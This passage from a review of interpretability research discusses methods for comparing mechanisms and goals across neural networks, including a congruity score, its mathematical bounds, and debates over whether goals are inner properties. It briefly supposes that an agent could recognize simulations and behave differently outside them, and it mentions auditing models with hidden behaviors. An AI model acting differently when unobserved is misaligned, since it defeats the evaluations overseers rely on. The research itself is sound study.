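In another experiment, Xu and Rivera took policies that had learned to drive a simulated taxi and changed 70 to 80 of each policy's 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers gave the damaged policies about the same score as the originals. Xu and Rivera count this as evidence against the classifiers, although they also question the test's definition of coherent behavior.

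### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm for a task without first working out what either algorithm is. If the test worked, researchers could explain a small network in detail and then check whether the explanation also applied to a large one.

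An interpretation here means a description of the algorithm. A network implements an interpretation if the description is a causal abstraction of the network. Interchange interventions test for this relation. Two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement both. This definition works even though one circuit can have many interpretations and many circuits can share one interpretation, because it compares all the networks that implement each interpretation.

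Nobody can list every network in such a family, so Sun and Toneva take a sample. They look for parts of a network that make no difference to the task and alter them. This produces a variant that should still have the same interpretation. To compare networks A and B, they ask two questions in every round:

- Are A's activations at least as close to those of a variant of A as to those of B?
- Are B's activations at least as close to those of a variant of B as to those of A?

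Two sets of activations are close if a linear formula can predict each from the other, so the order of the units doesn't matter. If A and B share an interpretation, then B is just another member of A's family, and the answer should be yes only about half the time. If they don't, each network should nearly always be closer to its own variant. After n rounds with y yes answers, the score is

congruity = 1 − |y/n − 1|.

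One hundred rounds contain 200 questions. The congruity is 1 if 100 of the answers are yes, 0.8 if 120 are, and 0 if all 200 are.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four began by sorting the list, while the other two looked for duplicates. One of those two replaced each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list. With three numbers, for example, (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1), which has no duplicates, but (1, 2, 2) becomes (0, 1, 1), which repeats the 1.

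They then trained 100 networks to implement each algorithm. The networks had between two and six layers and varied widely in size, and all were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting and looking for duplicates. The score can therefore measure degrees of similarity, even across networks of quite different shapes. However, the training pushed each network to copy the internal steps of a particular program, so networks that found the same algorithm on their own might resemble one another less.

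The next test had language models complete sentences about Mary, John and the drink. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes use the same circuit for this task, and that models from another family, Pythia, share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but models in one family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations alike for reasons unrelated to the task. Two of the smaller Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

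They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word and identifying parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all target words and symbols, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar than on meaning.

### How far the guarantees reach

Sun and Toneva support their method with mathematical bounds. One of them limits how different two interpretations can be:

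D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + s

D is the distance between the two families of implementations, and d measures how badly linear formulas predict one network's activations from the other's. The term s allows for approximation errors and for differences in the networks' outputs. Each κ measures how varied one family is, by the distance between its two most different members. A second bound works in the other direction, limiting how much the networks' activations can differ if their interpretations are close.

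The κ terms are a problem when comparing goals. "Sort the list, then check each number against its neighbor" is a fairly specific interpretation, so the networks that implement it are somewhat alike and κ is small. "Get to the cheese by whatever method" covers planners that work backward from the cheese, planners that work forward from the mouse and perhaps even lookup tables. Its κ is therefore huge, which makes the bound so loose that even a perfect match between two networks' activations would guarantee very little.

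The term s can also be large. It stays small only if a linear formula can nearly reconstruct each layer's activations from the network's final output. This condition is hard for an agent in a maze to meet, because its output is a choice between four moves, which is too little information to reconstruct a map of the maze.

The method might still be useful without the guarantees. Suppose a researcher has identified the goal of one maze agent and finds high congruity between that agent and a new one. That is some evidence that the new agent has the same mechanism, and hence the same goal. Low congruity would not be evidence of a different goal, because the new agent might be a different kind of planner with the same goal.

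Sun and Toneva explain that the changes a researcher makes to produce variants determine the level at which the test compares two networks. Sampling more varied networks would therefore allow a comparison of agents' goals only if the variants planned in different ways but sought the same thing. To make such variants, the researcher would already have to know which parts of the network carry the goal.

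### Are goals objective inner properties?

Rajcic and Søgaard go beyond doubting probes and hold that goal-directedness isn't an objective property at all. In their view, a measurement of it shows only how well a system fits the framework of the person measuring it. If several descriptions of a system's goal predict its behavior equally well in their own contexts, none of them is the true one. They also cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found neural activity in mice that tracked the animals' progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice could reach a goal reliably without representing it explicitly, so a search for a representation of the goal might fail.

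One proposal is to watch how agents behave over time in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect their goals. This would avoid some of the difficulties, but a simulation covers only the situations its designers include. An agent that can recognize simulations might also behave differently outside them.

Their failed probe does little to support their position, partly because, as they note when discussing agents that influence one another, failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. Their stronger argument is that one can always describe a goal in more or less detail.

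A fair test would use agents with different designs, without telling the teams studying them how they were trained. Several teams, each with its own framework and methods, would say what each agent's goal is and predict what it will do in new mazes and after specific interventions. If the teams regularly agreed and their predictions came true, it would be hard to maintain that the goals depended on the choice of framework. Rajcic and Søgaard could still say that the goals were patterns in behavior rather than inner properties, but correctly predicting the effects of the interventions would count against that too.

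### Looking for the goal at a higher level

Another response to multiple realizability is to describe mechanisms more abstractly. Networks that add on a clock differ in their weights, their circles and sometimes the shape of their representations, but they all combine evidence from several circles. Agents with the same goal might likewise share an outline, such as one part that stores the target's location and others that choose moves to reach it.

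In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend the use of such outlines. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these is the only real level of mechanism. Williams and colleagues argue that neural networks also have no single correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand, predict and control the network. Rajcic and Søgaard are two of the paper's nine authors, so they evidently don't think that multiple levels of description make the study of mechanisms pointless.

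This approach has a problem if the only outline general enough to cover every cheese-seeking agent is "something that makes the agent go to the cheese", which restates the behavior without describing the mechanism. This is a real risk because agents can differ greatly in how they mark a target, as the cheese-seeking mouse and the key-collecting agent do.

If the outline with a stored target is right, a new agent of any design should have some part of its network where overwriting the stored location redirects the agent. Researchers can test this. The outline would be wrong if agents that passed every behavioral test for seeking cheese repeatedly turned out to have no such part. If every replacement outline failed in the same way, that would count against the whole approach. One failed search would not be enough to reject the outline, since the picture-reading experiments show how much results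 can depend on the method.

### Combining behavior with internals

Williams and colleagues also think researchers should study both a network's behavior and its internals. They argue that a part of a network explains something only when researchers have shown what it contributes to the behavior of the whole. Behavior also helps researchers decide what to look for inside the network, especially in unusual cases where different algorithms would fail in different ways. Arghal and colleagues used both approaches, comparing a language model's moves in a grid with the best possible moves and probing its activations.

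Combining behavioral and internal evidence takes more work than using one kind, and it may be unnecessary. Suppose three teams predict what an agent will do in situations none of them has seen. One team has only records of the agent's past behavior, another can only examine and edit the network, and the third has both. If the team with both predicted no better than the team with only the records, over a wide range of agents, the internal evidence would be adding nothing. If the team with only the network did as well as the others, the behavioral records would be unnecessary.

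The *AuditBench* experiments come close to such a contest, and access to activations helped with only some of the models. But the AI investigator had to name each hidden behavior rather than predict what the model would do next. No one has yet run the contest for goals in networks of different designs.
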